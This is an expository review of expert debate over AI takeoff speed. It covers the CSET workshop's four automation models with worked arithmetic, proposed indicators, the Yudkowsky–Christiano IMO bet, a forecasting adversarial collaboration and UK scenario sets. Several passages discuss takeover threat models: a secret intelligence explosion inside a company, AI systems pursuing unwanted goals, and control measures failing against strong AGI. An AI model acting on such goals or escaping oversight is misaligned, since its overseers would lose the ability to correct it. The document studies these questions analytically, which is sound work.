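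The interviewers' wording may also have influenced the answers. Participants heard definitions of the key terms, which avoids some of the confusion that affected LEAP's scenarios. But the paper defines an intelligence explosion in two ways. One definition describes "exponential growth" in capabilities, and the other, in the interview script, describes "explosive growth" that goes "beyond our comprehension". Someone could easily accept the first and reject the second, because effective compute that grows tenfold every year is already growing exponentially, even if the yearly rate never increases.

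The order of the scripted questions may also have affected the answers. Before asking whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, interviewers asked them to compare their views with "AI 2027" and suggested how AI research might feed back on itself. Participants who had never considered this feedback loop therefore heard the argument for it before giving their opinion, which may have made them more ready to discuss an explosion as a natural consequence of automated research.

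Field proposes that a US government centre run an ongoing programme of anonymous interviews with researchers at the leading AI companies. Repeated interviews could show which arguments people abandon as AI improves, as long as the interviewers keep the questions and definitions the same.

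## A workshop that mapped the disagreement

AI researchers met to discuss an intelligence explosion well before companies were using AI to do AI research. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up a panel on AI's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, most of whom met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The subgroup that discussed the idea suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were, though some panelists also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better. The chairs gave no probabilities, so "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. About five years later, Selman wrote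 in a slide presentation, *Intelligence Explosion*, that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held its day-and-a-half workshop behind closed doors in July 2025. Participants came from leading AI companies, government, academia and civil society, and included AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

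In the first session, people from the companies described how they already used AI. One successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. A company employee had used internal tools to generate about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Nobody seems to have disputed these accounts, but participants disagreed strongly about where such uses of AI would lead.

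Helen Toner, who runs CSET, described an argument at the workshop in *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, Sayash Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of "AI 2027", were arguing so intensely before the first break that they carried on while everyone else went for coffee. Carlini kept asking the others to name the first point at which their expectations would differ. They found that they agreed on much of what would happen in 2026 and 2027.

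### Four models of automation

Toner and colleagues repeatedly found participants talking past each other because they imagined automation differently. The workshop report describes four of these views in words and stylized drawings, without equations. Simple arithmetic makes the differences clearer.

In the **explosion** scenario, AI does a growing share of AI research. At first it raises productivity by perhaps 20%, then makes research 10, 100 and eventually 1,000 times as productive as it would be with people working alone. Faster progress removes the remaining obstacles to automation, people are no longer involved in the research, and AI becomes far more capable than they are.

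**Fizzle.** AI again automates more and more of the research, but the research produces too little to keep the improvements compounding. Capabilities level off fairly early.

The difference between these two models depends on the returns to research, usually written r. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* illustrates r with software efficiency, which measures how well an algorithm uses computing power. If doubling the research input doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* counts all the research done so far as the input, and explains that growth does not accelerate if r is below 1.

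To see why, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling the total amount of research ever done takes 12 months. If r is 2, software is now four times as efficient and four times as many AI researchers are at work. The next doubling requires twice as much new research as the last one, but with four times the workforce it takes only 6 months, and the one after that takes 3. If r is 0.5, software becomes only 1.41 times as efficient, so the next doubling takes 17 months and the one after that 24. In general, each doubling takes

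2^(1 − r)

times as long as the one before. Good's argument leaves open whether successive redesigns get faster or slower, and in this simple model r decides it.

A constant r below 1 slows progress but never stops it. Progress would plateau only if r kept falling as the good ideas ran out. The value of r could also start above 1 and later drop below it, so an explosion and a fizzle might be two stages of the same takeoff. Forethought treats them this way when it estimates how much progress would happen before an explosion fizzles out. The arithmetic also assumes that labour is the only input. If experiments need computing power that isn't growing, four times as many AI researchers will do less than four times as much research.

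**Amdahl's law.** AI automates some research activities but not others. It might write code and run experiments, for example, but be unable to devise whole new research programmes or operate data centres. Amdahl's law comes from computer science, where it describes the limited gain from speeding up only part of a system. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, and the steps follow one another, the whole process goes

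1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. When 80% of the work becomes ten times as fast, the whole becomes 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% becomes instant, the whole runs at most five times as fast, because the remaining 20% takes as long as ever. Progress stays manageable and people remain closely involved.

Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly. By the same formula, it then needs to take over only a sixth of the work to raise productivity by 20%. A tenfold gain requires 90%, a hundredfold gain 99% and a thousandfold gain 99.9%. People who expect an explosion can therefore accept Amdahl's law, as long as they expect the share left for humans to shrink to almost nothing.

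**Expanding pie.** As AI takes over existing tasks, researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Toner compared this to the history of programming, in which people stopped using punch cards and low-level code and moved on to harder problems.

Suppose an advance takes 100 hours of human work, and AI then automates 80 of them. The next advance also needs 30 hours of work that nobody did before, such as checking thousands of AI-run experiments. People now spend 50 hours on it, so research goes twice as fast as before. Without the new work, it would go five times as fast. If AI keeps automating 80% of the human work and each advance keeps adding 30 new hours, the human work settles at 37.5 hours and the speed-up at about 2.7 times. But if the amount of new work halves each time, the human hours fall from 50 to 25 to 12.5, and the speed doubles with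 every advance. Toner and colleagues note that research may progress very rapidly in this model even though people stay central to it, so an expert can expect people to remain necessary and still expect a fast takeoff.

Toner left the workshop thinking that two questions mattered most. The first is whether AI will replace everything that human researchers do. People who answer no will probably favour Amdahl's law or the expanding pie. The second is how soon other bottlenecks would slow progress if AI did replace all of that work, which determines whether the result is an explosion or a fizzle.

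She also described a framework she had found helpful but left out of the report. If AI progress follows an S-shaped curve, people can disagree about how long the slow start lasts, how steep the middle is and how high the ceiling is. Two possible answers to each question make eight combinations, but she usually hears only two: a short start, a steep rise and a high ceiling, or a long start, a gradual rise and a low ceiling. When the podcast's host suggested that AI might level off well above human ability, Toner said this was close to her own default expectation. That view fits neither of the report's two clusters, which describe only the participants with strong views.

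### Why new evidence may not settle the argument

Toner and colleagues concluded that it would be hard to tell in advance, from evidence, whether the fast or slow cluster was right. In their example, someone who expects slow progress might point out that advanced models are still poor at using a mouse and keyboard, which suggests limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress can reply that the models merely lack good software tools and will improve quickly once they have them.

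In the other example, someone who expects fast progress points out that AI can do a growing share of research tasks, and argues that automating these will speed up the automation of the rest. A sceptic can reply that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and grade, so rapid progress on them would only bring researchers to the next obstacle sooner.

In both examples, one side explains away an awkward result. Evidence can also fail to settle an argument because both sides expected it. Suppose an observer thinks the fast and slow views are equally likely to be right. If the fast view gave AI a 90% chance of writing most code by 2026 and the slow view gave it 85%, seeing this happen should raise the observer's confidence in the fast view only from 50% to 51%. If the two views had given it 60% and 10%, confidence should rise to 86%. Carlini's question was meant to find an event to which the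 two views gave very different probabilities, and several participants later wrote in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that they were surprised to find no strongly held near-term disagreement.

The four models are hard to tell apart from early evidence. When AI does 80% of the work instantly, the speed-up is fivefold both in an explosion and under Amdahl's law with a permanent limit of 80%. The two cases differ only after that point. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace fits all four models.

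News about AI models hardly affects Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They wrote that disappointment with GPT-5 should not make anyone more sympathetic to it, and that a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone more sceptical. They expect AI's effects to be gradual because adoption is slow, even if capabilities advance rapidly, so a new model is the wrong kind of evidence for judging their position. They also accept that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly.

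AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the other camp's equally broad reply. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", writes on the team's behalf that they expect AI to begin improving itself recursively within two to ten years. They expect the resulting models to make the sceptics' calculations about what AI can't do "moot". The absence of such a loop would count decisively against the prediction only after ten years.

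Still, each of the four models rules something out:

| Model | What would count against it | When this could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does nearly all the research, but progress does not keep accelerating | After nearly full automation |
| Fizzle | With a fixed amount of computing power, each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last | Once AI does most of the research, or earlier if experiments can measure r |
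| Amdahl's law | AI takes over the work that was supposed to be the bottleneck | At any time, if someone has named the bottleneck |
| Expanding pie | AI does new kinds of work as soon as they arise, and research goes just as fast without people | In small projects first, then across a company |

The most decisive observations would come late, which supports Toner and colleagues' conclusion. But people can make earlier evidence more useful by saying in advance how long they expect their explanations to hold. Someone who blames poor tools for AI's trouble using a computer mouse could say how soon the trouble should end once the tools improve. A sceptic could list messy research tasks and give a date before which they expect AI to be unable to do them.

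Steve Newman, who helped organize the workshop or lead the drafting, came close to doing this. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, he drew on his experience as a software engineer. He and two friends built the first version of what became Google Docs in about four months, solving problems as they arose. His next company spent about 100 person-years on a system for analysing data, which needed long-term planning and judgement he lacked when he started. He therefore expects AI to need new skills for large projects, and thinks software engineering will not be fully automated until AI can lead projects of that size.

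When Newman wrote, AI could complete tasks of about two hours with 50% success. Reaching tasks of 100 person-years would take about 16 doublings, which would last until about the beginning of 2035 at seven months each, or until the early 2030s at four months each. OpenAI's target was an AI able to carry out large research projects independently by March 2028. Newman wrote that this would be far off the trend and would need a major breakthrough. If such an AI arrives by then, he could say a breakthrough made it possible, but because he gave a date, readers will be able to tell if he relies on that exception.

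One reader objected that a typical research project on language models takes only three or four months, so AI research may be easier to automate than software engineering. A three-month project for one person is about 500 hours of work, which is eight doublings from two hours. At four months per doubling, AI would reach that length in mid-2028. Newman's and this reader's forecasts could differ by years even if they agreed about the trend, because they disagree about how large a project AI has to manage.

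Narayanan may have named a test of his own. According to a comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. People could still disagree about what counts as "fairly general-purpose".

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more hopeful, arguing that experts disagree mainly because studies of r have so far used flawed data and models. If so, better experiments could reduce the disagreement before anyone fully automates AI research. They would help most in judging whether to expect an explosion or a fizzle, but would do little to persuade anyone who thinks, like Narayanan and Kapoor, that the limits lie outside the AI system.

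### Does skill at AI research carry over?

Participants also disagreed about how well an AI that can do AI research would do at other tasks. Some found it self-evident that it would succeed at many of them. According to Toner, they think it could train a model for almost any purpose, perhaps after a week of gathering data. Others thought it would still struggle to design new molecules or predict how foreign governments would react, because people learn such things by trying them in the world. Toner said she leaned somewhat towards the second view on tasks that depend on wide deployment and adoption.

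The workshop report traces this disagreement to two questions. One is how much data an AI needs to learn a new task (its sample efficiency), since AI companies can easily collect data about their own research but have much less about manufacturing or medicine. The other is how much progress in a field depends on serial experiments, where researchers need the result of one before they can design the next.

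Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, and each takes a month to plan and six months to run. The project lasts 70 months. An AI that plans instantly cuts this to 60 months, however intelligent it is. Abhi Mahajan, who develops AI for cancer treatment and appeared in the same podcast episode, gave the toxicity of drugs as an example. A drug may cause harm within seconds or only after years, and researchers can often find out only by testing it in a living body. Simulations and automated laboratories could shorten the wait, but Toner and colleagues think it is unclear how well these will work in different fields.

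If skill at AI research carries over easily to other fields, huge effects on the rest of the world could follow soon after AI research is automated. Otherwise, there will be a delay in which governments could respond, but only if they know that AI research has sped up. Toner and colleagues warn that the speedup might happen secretly inside a company, with few visible effects at first.

### What the participants wanted to measure

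Although they doubted that data would end the argument, participants agreed that collecting it would be very valuable. They generated and ranked a long list of possible indicators, meaning measurements that could show how far automation has gone and what it is doing to the pace of research. The report includes 14 of them and marks those that seemed especially valuable or especially feasible to collect now:

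| | Especially feasible | Not marked as feasible |
|---|---|---|
| **Especially valuable** | Length of tasks AI can complete; pace of AI research progress; impressions of company researchers | "Messy" tasks; learning new facts and skills on the fly; size and sophistication of tasks that companies delegate to AI |
| **Not marked as valuable** | Benchmarks for engineering; benchmarks for conducting experiments; gap between internal and public models | Benchmarks for research ideas; benchmarks for strategy and leadership; research spending; hiring and layoffs; changes in the tasks that research involves |

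A messy task has vague instructions, depends on a lot of context, involves other people or has no clear measure of success. Such tasks are directly relevant to the sceptics' argument that AI is automating only the tidy part of research. They are rare in tests of AI because tidy tasks are easier to write and grade.

The four kinds of benchmark form a hierarchy, from engineering at the bottom through experiments and ideas to strategy at the top. Benchmarks can give early warning, since an AI has to be capable of a task before a company can use it for that task. But Toner and colleagues knew of none for ideas or strategy, and they warned that signs of progress there might not appear until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggested watching how quickly AI advances through engineering and experiments. This helps only if ideas and strategy need more of the same ability,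 which sceptics dispute.

Information from inside companies reflects real use, but it arrives later and companies may not want to share it. The organizers rated researchers' impressions as valuable and feasible to collect, but noted that they can mislead. They also cited a study in which AI tools slowed some software developers. Interviews like those of Field and colleagues could therefore serve as an indicator as well as a record of opinion, preferably alongside measurements of the actual pace of research.

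The most direct test of the expanding pie model is whether people keep taking on new kinds of research work as AI takes over the old ones. Toner and colleagues explain that this would be evidence of a continuing role for human researchers, but, surprisingly, the indicator has neither mark. Without it, an observer who sees that people still work at an AI company can't tell whether they are finishing the old tasks or starting on many new ones.

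Companies mostly choose which figures to publish, and may favour those that attract investors. Anthropic has since reported that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. By Amdahl's law, if coding had been half of the research work and became eight times as fast, the whole process would go only 1.8 times as fast. Readers can learn little from this figure about which of the four models is right unless they also know what share of the work coding was and what the engineers now do instead.

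The ranking has had some influence on policy proposals. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* builds on CSET's findings to propose five categories of information to disclose. The first three are general AI progress, AI's ability to do specific research tasks, and companies' own progress towards automation, and they closely resemble the workshop's three groups of indicators.

### How the report was written

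Fourteen people wrote the workshop report. Six of them had organized the workshop, led the drafting or both. The fourteen thanked six other participants who had contributed greatly to the discussion but could not take part in the writing. Of the four people who argued through the coffee break, Greenblatt and Larsen helped write the report, and Carlini and Kapoor were among those thanked.

The report cites "AI 2027", which Larsen co-wrote, as an example of the fast cluster, and "AI as Normal Technology", which Kapoor co-wrote, as an example of the slow one. Larsen also helped write the report, but nobody who wrote "AI as Normal Technology" did. The drafting was still not one-sided, because Newman, another of the report's writers, had argued in print against some of the reasoning behind short timelines. The drawings of Amdahl's law and the expanding pie, the two models in which people stay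 involved, also closely adapt ones that Kapoor, a leading sceptic, had posted in September 2025, and the captions credit him.

The authors use different wording for different levels of agreement. They describe a "broad consensus" that an intelligence explosion is possible and warrants preparation now. Most participants expected companies to make more use of AI in research, and participants generally supported greater transparency. The authors report what "some" and "other" participants believed about whether skill at AI research carries over. "Several" emphasized the risk of AI systems pursuing unwanted goals, which could emerge by accident in training or be instilled on purpose by malicious people. "Some" with government experience spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally, and the authors themselves add that strict legal requirements could make companies more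 guarded. The workshop did not produce strong policy recommendations, so the authors listed options.

The paper gives no vote counts or attendance figures, so "some" could mean three people or half the room. The authors concluded from their own reading of the discussions that evidence may not settle the argument, and they don't report that participants voted on it.

The consensus that an explosion is "possible" is a weak one, because someone who gives it a 2% chance can agree with someone who gives it 60%. A 2% chance would also have been consistent with the AAAI panel's scepticism in 2009. The wording of the two reports makes it look as though expert opinion changed greatly in sixteen years. Selman's slides suggest that it did change, but without probabilities from either meeting, nobody can tell by how much.

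## Debates, bets and joint statements between opposed camps

When named opponents argue in public, readers can follow the argument to the first step on which the two sides disagree. A survey cannot record that step, but a debate between two people shows only what those two think.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long warned about the dangers of AI, debated takeoff in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky argued that takeoff would be local and sudden. A single project would build an AI that could improve its own design, and each improvement would help it find the next. Within weeks or even hours, the AI could become more capable than everyone else put together.

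Hanson expected the gains from AI to spread across the whole economy, but he still thought growth could be fast. World output began doubling far more often after people took up farming, and again after the Industrial Revolution. He thought another jump of that size could make it double every few weeks or months. In the earlier jumps, though, no single village or factory outgrew the rest of the world, because others copied its methods or bought what it made. A survey with questions only about growth might have put both Hanson and Yudkowsky in the fast camp.

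Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky thought capability comes mostly from a few deep insights, so one team could find them first and keep a huge lead. He pointed to the small differences between human and chimpanzee brains. Hanson replied that people had pulled ahead of chimpanzees largely by sharing what they learned. He thought capability depends on a great many small pieces of knowledge, which no team can collect alone, so each team does better by trading with the others.

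Yudkowsky was still arguing about this in 2021, now with Paul Christiano. In a transcript of a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger asked why it matters for takeoff that most innovations have had little impact. He said it is simply a fact about the world whether there is an algorithm within reach that could do science as well as a person without vast computing power. That is true, but nobody knows yet whether there is one, and the record of past inventions is one of the few guides to how likely it is.

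### Looking for something to bet on

Christiano expected AI to transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky doubted there would be time for that. In November 2021 they looked for a prediction they disagreed about. Yudkowsky suggested several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a company spending $10 trillion to train one model and world output doubling within a four-year period before the world ended. Christiano replied that he expected training runs of that size only after people had faced the danger of misaligned AI.

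Christiano offered a softer version of the bet on growth, giving a 25% chance that automation would bring four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Four years at 10% compound to 46%, well short of a doubling. Yudkowsky could hardly win this bet before 2045 unless the end of the world looked too close to leave time for four such years, and Christiano admitted that paying out just before the end was unsatisfying. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

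Yudkowsky and Christiano settled for forecasting whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a similar event at about 8%. Yudkowsky thought this too low and said "at least 16%". Christiano started below 4%, but raised his figure to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Four of the six problems are enough for gold in some years, and an AI might meet an easy set in one of the four contests. He kept 4% as his estimate for an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picked problem 6.

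Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) set out the odds for a bet that staked credibility rather than money. It also recorded what Christiano would conclude from each result.

### What the gold medal was worth

Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's model scored 35 of 42 points, and the company said it had worked under the same rules as the contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet. The terms caused some confusion, and a comment on a prediction market about the bet noted that the two men had spoken at different times of "the end of 2025" and of the 2025 contest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

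A neutral reader who began by trusting the two men equally can apply Bayes' rule:

odds in favour of Yudkowsky = 1 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 2

The reader's confidence in Yudkowsky rises from 50% to 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.84 / 0.92, and confidence in Christiano would have risen only to 52%. Christiano called the gold win one "bit" of credit, or one doubling of the odds.

That update is the most the bet can justify, because it assumes both men derived their numbers from their theories. Yudkowsky had doubled a website's forecast, and Christiano described his figure as an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the numbers reflected the theories, and that otherwise both theories implied 12%. Gold was then 13% likely on Yudkowsky's view and 11% likely on Christiano's, so the reader's confidence in Yudkowsky's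 view rises from 50% to 54%. One commenter proposed an even smaller update, and Christiano largely agreed. Five independent wins at two to one would raise the same reader's confidence from 50% to 97%, and Christiano said he would have preferred a larger set of bets.

It is also unclear what the result implies about takeoff. Christiano wrote in advance that gold would raise his probability of a hard (very fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But he also wrote that the question had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine.

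The way AI reached gold suggests that the second point deserves more weight. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver standard the year before by solving four problems, some of which took up to three days. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had managed. So AI reached gold sooner than Christiano expected, but without an obvious jump, which is better evidence about timelines than about takeoff speed. One commenter on the bet admitted losing track of which disagreement had produced it, since Christiano had expected both late arrival and smooth progress.

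His 4% forecast about the hardest problem fared better. Neither company's model solved problem 6 in 2025. Google DeepMind's systems had solved it in 2024, but under his rule the hardest problem that year was problem 3, which they did not solve.

Both men had also given gold low odds, which shows that opponents who disagree widely about takeoff can lean the same way on the question they bet on. An early trader on the prediction market reported pushing its price down from 58% to 40%. A forecaster who stayed at 40% would have earned two and a half times as much credit as Yudkowsky and five times as much as Christiano.

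### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute searched more systematically for such questions through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of 11 participants. The "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The organisers expected the "concerned" group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

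The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a call with someone from the other side, where they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The project considered about 250 ideas for cruxes and collected forecasts on the best ones.

After eight weeks, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Little of this change was due to the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the response of governments and the public to AI after the release of GPT-4.

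The institute had seen the same thing in a larger tournament in 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters barely changed each other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Some critics blamed a lack of engagement. The 2023 project makes that explanation less likely, because each group could afterwards state the other's main arguments much as that group did. Adversarial collaborations in other research areas have had mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

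Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask directly about takeoff speed, but they found large differences in how fast the two groups expected AI to change the world:

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
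| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI, including but not limited to extinction, within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The groups agreed almost exactly that very capable AI would arrive this century, but disagreed about what would follow. The typical sceptic seems to have expected it to take centuries for such an AI to hold more power than people. In their written reasons, sceptics cited a long tail of tasks that would still need humans, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption. Concerned participants thought human-level AI would speed up its own development and could act through people or computer systems without needing robots. The groups gave similar estimates of severe harm over a thousand years, though the concerned group expected most of it before 2100.

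One of the better cruxes was whether, by 2030, the computing power needed to match the best results in some major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. Both groups thought this could hardly happen unless AI was improving its own efficiency. The concerned group gave it a median probability of 16.5%. If it didn't happen, their median forecast of catastrophe would fall from 25% to about 23%, so nearly all of the disagreement would remain even after a clear answer.

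Each group would also have learned a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. For the concerned group, the most informative question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, would halve their estimates of catastrophe by 2030. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said this would not affect their forecasts. A debate between respected spokesmen may therefore persuade only people who already trust them.

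### Cotra and Narayanan on a speed limit

In April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan discussed Narayanan's claim that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan doubted that anyone could turn this claim into a yes-or-no question for a forecasting site. He proposed instead that people with opposing worldviews each choose a collection of indicators, and that others then judge which worldview had fitted events better. This would avoid testing a large claim with one narrow question, as a bet on a medal does, though people could still dispute the final judgement.

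Narayanan argued that an AI that books travel or plans weddings has to handle unusual cases, and that it can learn many of these only by doing real tasks in real organisations. He added that collecting this experience takes time and that customers don't want to suffer from the AI's mistakes. Cotra asked what would happen if training on games, code and simulations carried over to such work. Narayanan agreed that this would be strong evidence against a speed limit.

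She then suggested an experiment that wouldn't have to wait for a commercial product, in which a small team would try to build an agent that did such a task reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said success would be "super convincing", because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. But he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents reliable. The test of a general-purpose personal assistant by 2026, described earlier, also came from one of Cotra's questions.

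Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about what happens inside AI companies. Cotra feared that companies would use AI almost entirely to develop better AI, so that the outside world would see little change until a very capable system arrived. Narayanan replied that a slow takeoff was "core to my thinking" and that, whatever happened inside the companies, the effects outside would be gradual. Cotra thought he was asking when AI would have spread through every occupation, including the most cautious ones, whereas she was asking where it would first have explosive consequences, which might be among criminals and other reckless users who don't wait for regulators.

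When she asked why he expected enough warning, Narayanan said that progress is continuous by default, that good research can help keep it so, and that without continuity policymakers would be asked to prepare for something like an alien landing. The third is a reason to want continuity, but it doesn't make continuity more likely. He was more concrete about what would change his mind, saying it would be "really strong evidence" if outsiders could see AI systems inside companies working at the level of team leaders and handling large sums of money. A survey would have recorded that Narayanan expected slow takeoff, but probably not what evidence would lead him to abandon that view.

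### What the opponents could sign together

In November 2025, Asterisk published a joint statement that grew out of the argument at CSET's workshop. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen represented "AI 2027", and Narayanan and Kapoor represented "AI as Normal Technology". Carlini had brought them together and written the first draft. The statement lists eleven points of agreement, five about how AI will develop and six about policy. Several points depend on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, including learning and adapting, but faster and cheaper.

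The two sides often meant different things by the same sentence:

| Shared statement | "AI 2027" authors | "Normal Technology" authors |
|---|---|---|
| Until strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | That period will probably end within a decade | Strong AGI needs feedback from the real world, so no laboratory will simply build it |
| AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | Some benchmarks are important evidence about AI R&D automation | High scores don't make the real job easy to automate, and people will still do many jobs better in 50 years |
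| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Agreed "only barely", with medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not expected any time soon |
| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | They expect AI research to produce an explosion | They expect obstacles such as a lack of real-world data |

Both sides supported independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, but disagreed about how much this matters. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on other ways of controlling AI, which "AI 2027" expects to fail against strong AGI.

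One objection is that people drafting a joint statement will choose claims that are easy to sign. Some of the wording supports this, including two claims that almost no outcome could contradict. The authors think it "possible" that AI will beat experts on every major benchmark by 2027 or 2028, and none would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight by the end of 2029.

They reply that they had first looked for disagreement at the workshop, without success. Two of their points are also concessions, one from each side. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. The "AI 2027" side accepts that automating parts of AI research will speed up the whole only moderately. Moderate acceleration would therefore not show which side is right, and both sides promised to develop measurements that would distinguish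 their two futures earlier. A reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, which the statement leaves open.

The choice of spokesmen also leaves out people with intermediate views. The median expert on LEAP's panel, who expected AGI around 2050 if it came this century, had no representative. In the adversarial collaboration, the organisers deliberately recruited from opposite ends and chose nobody for holding a view in between. Yet the highest forecast among the sceptics was 3% at the start, and the lowest in the concerned group was 4%, although the groups' medians were 25 points apart. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted strong disagreement because they were trying to explain it, and they checked how their best crux would affect all 121 possible pairs of opponents. It narrowed the gap for some pairs, made no difference for many, and widened the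 gap for a few.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the two camps' positions as separate worldviews rather than points on a scale, and they resist the idea that the truth must lie between them. Their guide has a section on why a "middle ground" with "AI 2027" is hard to find. They may be right about the theories, but many experts combine them, expecting, for example, fast progress inside companies and slow adoption outside.

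A joint statement also goes out of date when only one side changes its mind. In November 2025 all the signatories thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of probabilities for comparable AI arriving before 2028, with the top of the range above 50%. Anyone who put the chance that high could no longer have signed.

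## Scenario sets and tabletop exercises

People who disagree about takeoff speed can write a scenario set together because it describes several contrasting futures and leaves open which one will happen, whereas a joint statement can include only what both sides accept. Government officials use these sets for planning by imagining a policy in each future and looking for futures in which it fails. A scenario set therefore records which takeoff speeds its writers thought worth preparing for, whether or not they expected any of them.

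### How 32 combinations became five stories

The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, built its first AI scenarios quickly in 2023 so that they could inform the AI Safety Summit that November. It consulted over 70 experts and published the results as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The second edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), explains the method.

The team first chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI but are hard to predict. These were how capable AI becomes, who controls it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations.

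Some of these combinations are inconsistent. To find them, the team used morphological analysis, in which analysts compare the possible outcomes of different uncertainties in pairs and discard any combination that contains an incompatible pair. For example, if they decide that people would not use AI very widely if it were very unsafe, they discard eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can turn out in eight ways.

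The checks left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, rather than the five most likely. The team left out any future action by the UK government so that officials could test their own policies. It also avoided largely benign futures.

For the second edition, published in June 2026, the team separated job losses from the use of AI. This made six uncertainties, which it scored from 1 to 5:

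| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continued | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continued | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Taken off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

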